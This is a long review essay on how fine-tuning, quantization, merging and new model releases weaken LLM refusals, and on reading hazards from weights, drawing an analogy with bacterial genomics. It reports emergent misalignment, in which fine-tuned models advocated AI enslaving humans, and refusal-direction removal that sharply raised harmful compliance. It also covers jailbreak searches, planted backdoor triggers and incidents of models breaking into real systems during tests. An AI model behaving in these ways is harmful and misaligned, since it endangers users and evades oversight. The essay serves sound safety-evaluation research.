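Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on general-purpose instructions, and both gave more harmful answers afterwards. Later teams found the same effect in other models, but they usually trained only one model per setting, so they could not tell how much of a change was due to chance.

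In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning to see how much the harmfulness of the resulting models varied. They trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of two public general-instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, that contained no safety-related questions. They ran each of the four combinations of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

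The score rose substantially in all four combinations, but by amounts that varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, the five Llama models trained on Dolly scored between 0.73 and 0.82 after the fourth pass, a difference of about 40 harmful answers. Some of that spread is sampling noise, because the models chose their words partly at random, but noise alone would typically spread five tests of a single model by about 0.05 or less. The seed therefore probably mattered, although this was the widest gap among many comparisons. Testing any one of the five models would have shown that fine-tuning had weakened its refusals.

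The damage seems to come mainly from new content. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with answers Llama had written, harmfulness rose far less. Very little new content may be enough to cause damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca raised the success rate of attacks from zero to 59.6% on one version of Llama 3 and from zero to 85.7% on another. The same training did much less damage to two other abilities the models had acquired.

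Continued fine-tuning can reverse some of the harm it first causes. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on tasks such as school mathematics and science questions. Harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes through the data and then became less common. The two larger models, with eight billion weights each, gave harmful answers about as often at the end as they had before fine-tuning. A test partway through would have overstated the danger of the versions that people would probably use.

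Some of the apparent harm was a measurement error. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter also replied to harmful requests with single letters, and the automated judge marked many of these replies unsafe. The models had lost the ability to answer properly, but these replies weren't evidence that they had become less safe.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also produce harmful behaviour that no user requested. Training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in many unrelated situations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered it by training GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). Afterwards, the model sometimes answered harmless questions on other subjects with illegal advice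 or said that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The misaligned models typically kept refusing explicit requests for harmful help, so an auditor who tested only refusals could have judged such a model about as safe as its parent.

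In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how consistently the effect occurs by training 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two seeds each. The eight questions had been picked for their interesting answers, and the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was only 6%, so they wrote a broader test. Each model completed each of 240 neutral sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They measured the effect as the difference in average score between the secure and insecure versions.

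Two of the 12 models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, three with one seed, and seven with neither.

| Model | Billions of weights | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second only |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second only |
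| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second only |

The line between consistent and inconsistent models is less sharp than these labels suggest. Llama's effect of 0.99 with the first seed did not count as significant, but Qwen3-235B's effect of 1.02 did. Two seeds are also very few, since a model that became misaligned in half of all runs would do so with both seeds a quarter of the time and with neither seed another quarter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers a partial remedy for models trained only once. It estimates the variation between seeds from models trained several times and adds it to the uncertainty of the others, assuming that all the models vary equally.

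Larger models were more susceptible. Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the average effect was 0.67, mostly because of the models with more than 200 billion weights. Betley and colleagues report a similar pattern. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models, but the rate of misaligned answers reached about 50% in GPT-4.1. Testing a small member of a family could therefore miss a problem that the same fine-tuning data would cause in a large one.

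The count of two in 12 applies to insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all of them became misaligned, though some of the test questions, about harm and safety, were close to the training subject. They also reproduced the original result in GPT-4o. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found the effect in more models, and also when the training data were answers people had written on a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones. This partly answers the objection that the effect might depend on artificial training data.

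Small details of the data can still change the result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one 14-billion-weight Qwen model alternately on bad and good financial advice. The bad advice caused emergent misalignment. Then 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse it, and more bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the team made the lengths similar, the bad advice misaligned the model again. The study reproduced the basic effect, so it mainly shows how hard emergent misalignment is to predict from a description of the data.

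It is also unclear whether stopping training early would prevent misalignment. In five of the seven cases where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, they could have stopped training before it appeared, and the model would have kept at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues, who followed five seeds of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, doubt that early stopping is a general solution because the model was still improving at its task after misalignment had begun to grow.

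A model made by distillation may inherit a harmful tendency that reading its training data would not reveal. In an experiment from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned teacher model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training a student model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned.

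### Fine-tunes that people have published

Researchers made all the fine-tunes described so far for their own experiments. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead tested models that other people had posted on Hugging Face. They began with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models and cut the list roughly in half with a keyword search. A language model then rated how well each remaining derivative's description documented its task, method, data and safety. They picked a varied selection by hand from the best-documented ones.

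The final set had nine versions of Llama-3.2-1B (the base model, the official chat model and seven public derivatives) and five of Qwen3-1.7B (the official chat model and four public derivatives). The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each version's score and that of its group's official chat model. A minus sign means a worse score.

| Version | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests |
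|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | |
| Base model | −17 | −35 | +4 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14 | −30 | −1 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −6 | +4 | −2 |
| code-instruct | −3 | −2 | +13 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2 | +16 | +10 |
| Abliterated | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6 | +12 | −1 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | −13 | −16 | −9 |
| hh_harmful | −3 | +3 | −19 |
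| DynaGuard-1.7B | 0 | −4 | −23 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18 | +8 | −30 |

On average, the Qwen derivatives resisted harmful requests slightly better than their parent. But Sushi-Coder became considerably less safe, while Qwen3-1.7B-FC became safer but also refused far more harmless requests. General ability fell in all 12 versions, so some may have scored higher on safety because they had become worse at giving any useful answer.

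The models' names and descriptions were poor predictors of how much resistance to harmful requests they lost. Sushi-Coder, a programming model, lost much more than hh_harmful, whose name suggests training on harmful examples. Abliterated, which was altered to remove refusals, lost only two points. An auditor who picked derivatives by their stated purpose would have tested some of the wrong ones.

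Two of the 11 public derivatives lost more than ten points on harmful requests, but the sample cannot show how common such changes are. It favours well-documented models, and Han and Takahashi deliberately included some that their makers intended to be unsafe. Even if the sample were random, two out of 11 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 2% to 52%.

### Compressed and merged copies

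Chat models that run on phones and laptops are usually compressed from 16 bits per weight to four. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their compressed copies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and with 34.8% after compression. The compressed copy also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so it was not better at recognising harm. In another test, compression made Qwen2.5-3B more compliant.

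The shifts depended on the particular rounding errors that compression introduced, not on the number of bits. When Kaya added artificial errors of the same size to the weights, their average effect was close to zero. Another common four-bit format produced no shift in either model. Kaya therefore recommends comparing every compressed version with its original.

Some drops in refusals are much larger, and ordinary quality checks can miss them. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 45 compressed versions of six models. In nine versions, text quality stayed the same or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

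People can also merge models by combining the weight changes that separate each one from a common ancestor. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged a harmless mathematics skill into three chat models and tested them with a fixed set of 400 harmful requests. The Qwen and Llama parents answered 20% and 17% of the requests, and their merged versions answered no more than they did. The Mistral parent answered 48%, and its merged versions answered between 51% and 65%. A parent with weak refusals may be more likely to lose them in a merge, but three models are too few to establish that.

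### Other sizes and later releases

Sister models can differ from the tested one in size, training data and design at once. Mitra (2026) studied four generations of Google's open Gemma models in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*. An automated search varied jailbreak prompts and kept the best one for each combination of strategy, disguise and type of harm. Mitra ran the search three times per model and recorded how many of the saved prompts produced harmful answers.

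| Generation | Billions of weights | Average success | Range over three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 | 21.3% | Not given |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 19.0% | 9.7–30.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 33.7% | 32.9–35.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 12.3% | 7.5–14.8% |

Every search against Gemma 3 succeeded more often than any search against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But Mitra warns that three seeds per model are too few to establish statistical significance. The lowest possible p-value for two groups of three is 0.10, by the same kind of count that Jose and Stastny used. An earlier version of the paper reported p-values of about 0.03 because of a programming error.

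The three seeds also varied only the attack search, not the training. They show how much the result depends on chance in the search, but not whether Google would get an equally vulnerable model by training Gemma 3 again. The comparison cannot separate the effect of a new release from the effects of size and image processing, because each generation Mitra tested was larger than the last and Gemma 3 was the first that could process images.

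An improvement in the overall rate can hide a problem in one area. Success on cybercrime prompts fell from 83% in Gemma 3 to 2% in Gemma 4. On misinformation prompts, Gemma 4's rate was still 53%, compared with 17% for Gemma 2, although the Gemma 4 figure varied widely between searches.

When Mitra replayed the saved successful attack prompts on a different generation, only 1.4% to 7.9% produced harmful answers. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the best prompts lost only about 7% of their effect between runs of one recipe. Comparing the two results isn't a fair measure of how much more generations differ than runs do, because Mitra's search tailored its prompts to one model, and they would probably have succeeded less often even on a close sibling. Still, a developer who tests a new release only with the jailbreaks that worked on the old one could easily conclude that it is safer than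 it is.

Within a model family, neither size nor recency reliably predicts how badly a model will behave. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with their mistakes, in Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash (1.94 against 1.71), but in generation 3.0 it was slightly less so (1.46 against 1.53). *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Its clearest finding about misconduct rates was that they were higher in newer versions of Grok and GPT.

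Models may still be getting safer overall. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), larger and more recent models tended to commit fewer safety violations. After the researchers adjusted for size and release date, a model's family explained none of the remaining variation. If that holds elsewhere, we can learn little about a model's safety from tests of its sister beyond what we could predict from its size and release date.

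### What a test of the parent can establish

A parent model's refusal rate is probably a good estimate of its eight-bit copy's rate. None of the eight-bit copies in Kaya's experiment showed a net shift in refusal rate, although the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. Four-bit copies and merged models need their own refusal tests, and so do fine-tunes, even those trained on harmless data.

Several fine-tunes made from the same parent with the same data may not all need testing for weaker refusals. In Fraser and colleagues' experiment, refusals weakened with every seed, so testing one fine-tune would have revealed the problem. Emergent misalignment is less predictable. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models showed a significant effect with only one of two seeds, so testing a single fine-tune of each could have missed it.

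Dangerous knowledge seems to change less than refusals. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged chat models with their own base models in different proportions. Safety scores for toxic language fell to about the level of the base model, but Qwen-2.5-7B's score on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed between 60% and 62%. Testing the parent's helpful-only version can therefore give a reasonable first estimate of what a compressed, merged or lightly fine-tuned copy could do if its refusals failed. It does not set an upper limit, because fine-tuning on specialist data can teach a model dangerous skills that the parent lacked.

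A sister model of a different size or release needs its own full test. Results from a small model are especially weak evidence that a large one is safe to fine-tune, because emergent misalignment was strongest in the largest models.

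## Can a model's hazards be read from its weights, as a strain's are from its genes?

A laboratory can test whether a strain of bacteria resists an antibiotic by growing it with the drug, or by sequencing it and looking for known resistance genes. Testing a model's refusals is like growing the bacteria, because someone has to run the model and see what it does. If auditors could read hazards from the weights, they could screen thousands of fine-tunes without thinking of the right prompts for each one.

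### What a genome tells a biologist

After biologists sequence a strain's genome, software can list its genes and match them with their counterparts in other strains, which usually have similar sequences. Once researchers have learned what a gene does in one strain, they can predict its effect in any other strain that carries it.

These predictions are good but imperfect. *Antibiotic-Specific Genotype–Phenotype Concordance* (Alshehri, 2026) compared the resistance genes listed for about 10,000 isolates of *E. coli* and its close relative *Shigella* with laboratory tests of eight antibiotics. The genes correctly predicted the test result in 94% of 56,141 comparisons. Accuracy was 98.4% for tetracycline but 73.6% for amoxicillin with clavulanic acid.

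In 2,524 comparisons, the isolate had a resistance gene but the drug still worked. In another 923, or 7% of all resistant results, the isolate resisted the drug without any known gene to explain it. A resistance gene may be damaged or barely active, and bacteria can also become resistant in ways a list of genes does not capture, such as by losing the pores through which a drug enters the cell.

The poor result for amoxicillin and clavulanic acid came largely from one gene, TEM-1. It encodes an enzyme that breaks down amoxicillin, but clavulanic acid usually blocks the enzyme. No longer counting TEM-1 alone as a sign of resistance would raise accuracy to about 88%. The choice of catalogue of resistance genes can matter even more. In *Genomic diversity and antimicrobial resistance of Staphylococcus aureus in Saudi Arabia*, one catalogue identified 95% of the isolates that resisted the antibiotic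 cefoxitin, and another identified 0.4% from the same genomes.

High accuracy can also mislead when resistance is rare. For the antibiotic meropenem, Alshehri's gene-based predictions were 99.6% accurate, but they missed 14 of the 70 resistant results. Predicting that the drug always works would have been 98.9% accurate and missed all 70.

To make similar predictions for models, researchers would need parts they can match across models and a catalogue of what those parts do.

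### Genes and family trees for models

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) borrows a measure of distance from population genetics. Geneticists compare two populations by how common each allele, or gene variant, is in both. *PhyloLM* treats a model as a population, a prompt as a gene, and the token the model produces next as an allele, so running one prompt 32 times is like checking one gene in 32 individuals.

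If P₁(a|g) is how often the first model continues prompt g with token a, and P₂(a|g) is the same for the second model, their similarity is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

where each sum runs over all the prompts and tokens. The distance between the models is −log S. Suppose there is one prompt, which the first model continues with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time, while the second model uses each word half the time. The similarity is 0.5 / √(0.68 × 0.5), or about 0.86, and the distance is about 0.15. Two models that always behaved identically would have a distance of 0.

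The method needs only about 4,000 short queries per model. Yax and colleagues applied it to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, prompting them with the openings of mathematical texts and computer programs. The method mostly grouped the models into their known families. The distances also predicted about half of the variance in benchmark scores, even for families the team had left out of the fitting.

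PhyloLM's "genes" are samples of a model's behaviour, not of its weights. Two models can continue mathematical texts in nearly the same way and still differ in what they refuse. The tree also needs careful reading, because biologists' tree-building methods assume that common ancestors are extinct. Mistral 7B is still available alongside the models that people have made from it, so the tree shows parent and children together at the tips of its branches.

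Similarity between two models cannot show which came first, because it is the same in both directions. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers the order from the effects of fine-tuning, which makes a model assign a higher probability to the examples it is trained on. Models made from the fine-tuned model tend to inherit that increase. On 25 small family trees built for the study, the method found the right parent for 74% of models when it had the fine-tuning examples, compared with about 17% or less for guessing.

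The method requires a list of the tasks the models might have learned, which an auditor may not have. But even if knowing a model's parent reveals no hazard directly, an auditor can use it to choose which attacks to try first. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that attacks developed against a base model work better on its derivatives than attacks developed against unrelated models do.

Laufer and colleagues treated the text describing each model as its DNA and found that, on average, two fine-tunes of the same parent were more alike than a fine-tune and its parent. Organisms that copy themselves with random mutations, such as bacteria, should show the opposite pattern. If each child changes a random 10% of its parent's traits, it matches the parent on 90% of them, but two children match each other on only about 81%, because a trait usually matches only if neither child changed it.

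Siblings can be more similar to each other than to their parent if they tend to change in the same direction. Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tunes tended to drop support for languages other than English and to replace restrictive licences with more permissive ones. The fine-tunes' descriptions were also about half as long as their parents' and more often contained automatically generated text.

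None of this measures the weights or behaviour, but refusals may follow the same pattern. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless instructions, refusals weakened whichever random seed they used. Two such fine-tunes could easily resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, and testing one would then be a better guide to the other than testing the parent.

### Do separate runs contain matching parts?

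The smallest candidate for a part is a neuron, a unit in the network that outputs one number for each token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. Over 100 million tokens, only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same inputs. Those neurons usually had a clear interpretation, but they were far too few to serve as a parts list.

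Many researchers therefore look for larger patterns. At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called *activations*, which define an arrow in a space with as many dimensions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network trained to rebuild each arrow by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions *features* and try to work out what each one represents from the texts that activate it.

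Features look more like genes than neurons do, but sparse autoencoders find different features in the same model, as if two gene-finding programs read the same genome and disagreed about most of the genes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, and only 30% of the features were shared. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used a stricter definition of a match and found that fewer than 4% of features matched between autoencoders trained on the same model.

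The disagreement may matter less than it seems from these figures. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information a model uses to predict text. The unstable features mostly fall within the same regions of the space each time, but each autoencoder divides those regions differently. They also tend to respond to rare, superficial details of the text, which is a concern for auditors because a secret phrase that triggers harmful behaviour might be such a detail.

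Comparing two training runs is also difficult because each may use different directions for the same information. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied nine small Pythia models trained from different seeds. By a common measure, 98% of the features in one model's dictionary had a match in another's. But when McCann used the first dictionary on the second model, it rebuilt the activations less accurately than guessing their average. Rotating the second model's activations to line up with the first's removed nearly all of the loss. The two models seem to have held similar information in different coordinates, and the high matching score did not indicate that the dictionary would fail.

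A similar approach can work across developers. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translated the activations of Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models into a shared space and trained one dictionary for all four. The shared dictionary was 93.8–98.8% as useful as dictionaries made for each model separately, measured by how well the models still predicted text. This is good evidence that different models have much in common internally. But a feature that is active once in a million tokens hardly affects how well a model predicts text on average, so a shared dictionary could score well and still omit a rare hazard.

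### How two runs refuse

Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment is a more direct test because it compared the mechanism of refusal in models from separate runs. For each of 12 models from three runs of one recipe, the team subtracted the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. The difference is called the *refusal direction*.

Removing this direction from a model's weights raised average compliance with plain harmful requests from 26% to 94%, according to WildGuard's labels. Chang and colleagues then compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.947 for models from the same run and −0.021 for models from different runs, so an auditor could not have used the refusal direction from one run to locate refusals in another.

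Removing another run's refusal direction from a model had almost no effect. As in McCann's experiment, it helped to rotate the direction first to fit the model's coordinates. Removing the rotated direction had at least half the effect of removing the model's own direction in 11 of 12 cases, and about 90% of the effect on average. With a rotation fitted to mismatched prompts, it had only about 4% of the effect. But the correctly rotated directions did not always point the same way as the model's own, so the experiment does not establish that the runs refuse by exactly the same mechanism.

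The team also asked whether these internal differences explained why different jailbreaks worked on different runs. For each prompt, they measured how far a model's activations pointed along its refusal direction. They then adjusted that one number in model M to match its relative level in model O, which came from another run, and let M answer. If M′ is the adjusted model and T is another model from M's own run, the effect is

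closure = (r(M′, O) − r(M, O)) / (r(M, T) − r(M, O))

where r is the corrected correlation between two models' lists of jailbreak success rates. A closure of 0 means that the adjustment made M no more like O, and a closure of 1 means that M became as similar to O as it was to T. In the first three pairs, the correlation rose from about 0.82 to about 0.90, compared with about 0.98 within a run. Over 12 pairs, the average closure was 0.492.

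One number per prompt therefore accounted for about half of the difference between runs. When the team assigned the numbers to the wrong prompts, M became much less like O, so the effect depended on how O had represented each prompt. The result also depended on where the team measured. At an earlier layer and position, which the team had chosen in advance, the average closure was only 0.029.

This is a promising way to study refusals, but it is not the same as reading them from the weights. The team had to run both models on every prompt to get the numbers, and half the difference remained unexplained.

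Researchers can easily mislabel a direction in a model's activations. Chang and colleagues calculated a "harm direction" from activations at the last token of each instruction. In 71 of 75 runs, the final token explained nearly all the variation along that direction, probably because 84% of the harmful examples ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. An auditor who trusted the label could have believed that the model was detecting harm when it was mostly detecting how an instruction ended.

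### Parts that fine-tunes inherit

Fine-tunes are easier to compare because they start from their parent's weights. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, normally keeps the same position in the parent and all its fine-tunes, so researchers can match it without first applying a rotation to align the models. This is closer to bacteria, where related strains have recognisable copies of genes from a common ancestor.

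Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used this advantage to study three misaligned fine-tunes of a small Qwen model, one trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each fine-tune, they found a direction in activation space that separated misaligned answers from acceptable ones. They then copied the outputs of the fine-tune's attention heads into the parent model, one head at a time, and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the parent's activations in that direction.

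Three heads appeared in the top five for all three fine-tunes. Three random sets of five would share at least one head only about once in a thousand tries. To check that the heads affected behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each fine-tune's top five with the parent's.

| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
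| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Moving their outputs from one fine-tune to another restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

These results suggest that different harmful data can change behaviour through some of the same heads. An auditor might therefore check those heads first in a new fine-tune of the same parent. But replacing the heads did not eliminate misaligned answers, so other parts of the model must contribute too. The behavioural test used only nine prompts, and all three fine-tunes had the same parent and training seed. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that the same heads might not matter in another architecture or with other seeds.

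*Model diffing* means comparing two models' internals to find what has changed. One common tool is a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of both models at once. It produces a single dictionary of features, some active in both models and others mainly in one. Researchers can then focus on the features that fine-tuning has added or strengthened.

According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a growing body of work shows that fine-tuning mainly adjusts circuits the parent model already had and adds few new abilities. That would help explain why a small amount of training can weaken refusals but leave knowledge almost unchanged. It also makes diffing more difficult, because a slightly strengthened feature is harder to notice than a new one. The paper's method is designed to detect these subtle changes, which standard crosscoders tend to miss.

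Other methods do not use a dictionary. *Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts the parent's weights from the fine-tune's, finds the main directions of the difference, and monitors the fine-tune for unusual activity along those directions. In tests on models with planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, the method detected a median of 100% of backdoor uses. It also detected 91% of questions about material that other models had been trained to forget. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the parent and the fine-tune give each possible next token over many texts, and looks for groups of tokens that the fine-tune scores higher than the parent does.

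A fine-tuned model can learn to describe how fine-tuning changed it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to bring up a specific topic whenever a user included a secret phrase. They then trained a small add-on that made such models name their hidden topics when asked. This worked far better than questioning the models without the add-on, and about as well as asking 20 questions that included the secret phrase.

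Diffing is probably the closest thing auditors have to reading a hazard from a model's weights. But researchers planted most of the behaviours in these tests, so they knew there was something to find and could check the answer. A diff also shows only what changed, so it may miss a dangerous skill or weak safeguard that the fine-tune inherited from its parent.

Researchers can also diff models with no common ancestor. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B. To check that the shared features corresponded, the researchers took directions that steer one model's behaviour and used the features to translate them for the other model, where they still worked. This approach might eventually help auditors compare separate training runs, although *Delta-Crosscoder* describes it as suited to large, stable differences.

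### Testing without a parts list

No one has yet produced a list of dangerous model parts that holds across training runs. Auditors can use a model's internals to decide where to look, especially if they have its parent model, but they still have to establish most hazards by observing the model's behaviour.

A clean test result is weaker evidence for a model than for a bacterium. If a good-quality genome contains no Shiga toxin gene, the strain almost certainly cannot make that toxin, even under conditions no laboratory has tried. A model's refusals don't give the same assurance about untried prompts. Suppose a model refuses all of 3,000 randomly chosen jailbreaks. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is then about 0.1%, by the same calculation that gives the number of strains to sequence. But that limit applies only to the collection of prompts the tester sampled from, and an attacker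 can write new ones.

A hidden trigger is the extreme case. A model with a backdoor could pass any number of ordinary tests and still be dangerous, because the questions may never include the secret phrase. Testing more siblings with the same questions would not solve this problem if each had its own trigger.

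## Where does the comparison with pathogens fail?

The researcher David Manheim argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences between AI and pathogens are more compelling than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which medicine increasingly understands, while AI could do harm through computer networks, courts, infrastructure and much else. Health agencies have large budgets and long experience of epidemics, whereas efforts to manage AI risk are new and small. Disease control also has reporting rules and authorities that receive the reports, and Manheim found nothing similar for AI.

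The point about reporting is now out of date in Europe. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers who sign the EU's voluntary code commit to reporting serious incidents, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected.

Manheim concedes that such differences are a reason for caution but not enough by themselves to rule out similar methods. A commenter on the post goes further and argues that a difference undermines an analogy only when somebody's point depends on it. By that test, two of Manheim's points matter a little here. AI can do harm in so many ways that an auditor has far more to test for than a list of toxin genes, and sampling a population takes an organisation like PulseNet. But neither point affects whether models in the same family differ in their hazards. Some of the objections more specific to the genomics argument are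 stronger.

### Every user gets the same weights

A developer can test one file of model weights and then serve exact copies of it to a hundred million people, so the test covers the weights that every user will get. Microbiologists have to sample because they can't examine a whole population. Guerra calls it impractical to sequence every strain of a species, and cites estimates that laboratories can grow only 0.1% to 1% of species of bacteria and similar microbes under standard conditions. A developer who can examine everything that users will receive seems to have no need to sample.

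This objection is correct for a decision about one release. A regulator that wants to know whether a particular set of weights will help people break into computer networks should test those weights, and testing other versions would mostly waste money. But many safety statements are about the training recipe or the model family.

| Statement | What it describes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
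| "These weights refused 98% of a set of harmful requests." | One model | Tests of those weights |
| "The chatbot on our website rarely writes attack code." | One model and the software around it | Tests of the whole service |
| "Leaving these documents out of pretraining makes models safer." | A recipe | Several runs with the documents and several without |
| "Recipe A resists jailbreaks better than recipe B." | Two recipes | Several runs of each |
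| "Our next release will be as safe as this one." | A family | Tests of the next release, or a record of how much releases differ |
| "People can safely fine-tune our open model." | A family | Tests of many fine-tunes |

A finding about one model may not hold for other models trained with the same recipe. Sellam and colleagues repeated BERT's training 25 times and compared the resulting models with Google's original checkpoint. The original scored within the range of the repeats on most tasks, but it scored higher than all 25 at recognising when two questions mean the same thing, and worse than the repeats at answering questions about a passage. Small differences in the training set-up may explain part of the gap.

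Researchers who compare fine-tuning recipes often overlook how much scores vary between runs of the same recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had judged each recipe by a single run. When the team repeated a recipe with different seeds, the variation between runs was about twice the usual error from using a limited number of questions. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), which describes a Turkish model with 151 million weights, reports a similar result. Three seeds of one recipe scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness, nearly the full range of the project's last 14 checkpoints, which came from all its recipes and scored between 75 and 82. Both projects were small, and larger models may vary less.

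The remedy is more runs, not more test questions. If single models typically differ from their recipe's average by s, the average of m independent runs has a typical error of

error = s / √m

In the jailbreak experiment, Chang and colleagues estimated s at 3.44 percentage points for the average success rate, as labelled by WildGuard. Averaging three runs reduces the error to 1.99 points, and reducing it to one point would take 12 runs. The recipes' averages had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, about the same as s, which is why comparing one model from each of two recipes so often ranks the recipes in the wrong order.

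Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap to put an error bar on a claim about a training recipe. It picks models at random from the available runs, allowing repeats, picks test questions in the same way, and calculates the average score. After many repetitions, the spread of the averages shows how much the result depends on the choice of models and questions. With only one model, every draw is that model, so the error bar leaves out the variation between runs.

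Developers and regulators also make inferences from one model to another. According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU code relaxes a publication requirement for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "insights from other deployed models" among the sources for its risk assessments. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it studied smaller ones, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It could not have tested the large model because that model did not exist yet. These inferences may all be reasonable, but how reliable they are depends on how much the models differ.

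### Developers know a model's ancestry

Microbiologists usually have to infer a strain's ancestry from its DNA, whereas a developer can record a model's training data, seed and every checkpoint. The developer also decides which sibling models to release, and those that stay in storage harm nobody.

That last claim holds only if nobody uses the model. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One of the four models was an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, and another was an internal research model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another internal model,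 which OpenAI paused access to after it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed.

These cases show that unreleased weights can do harm outside the lab, but not that unreleased siblings are more dangerous than released ones. The other two incidents at Anthropic involved production models, one of which, Claude Mythos 5, worried the company most.

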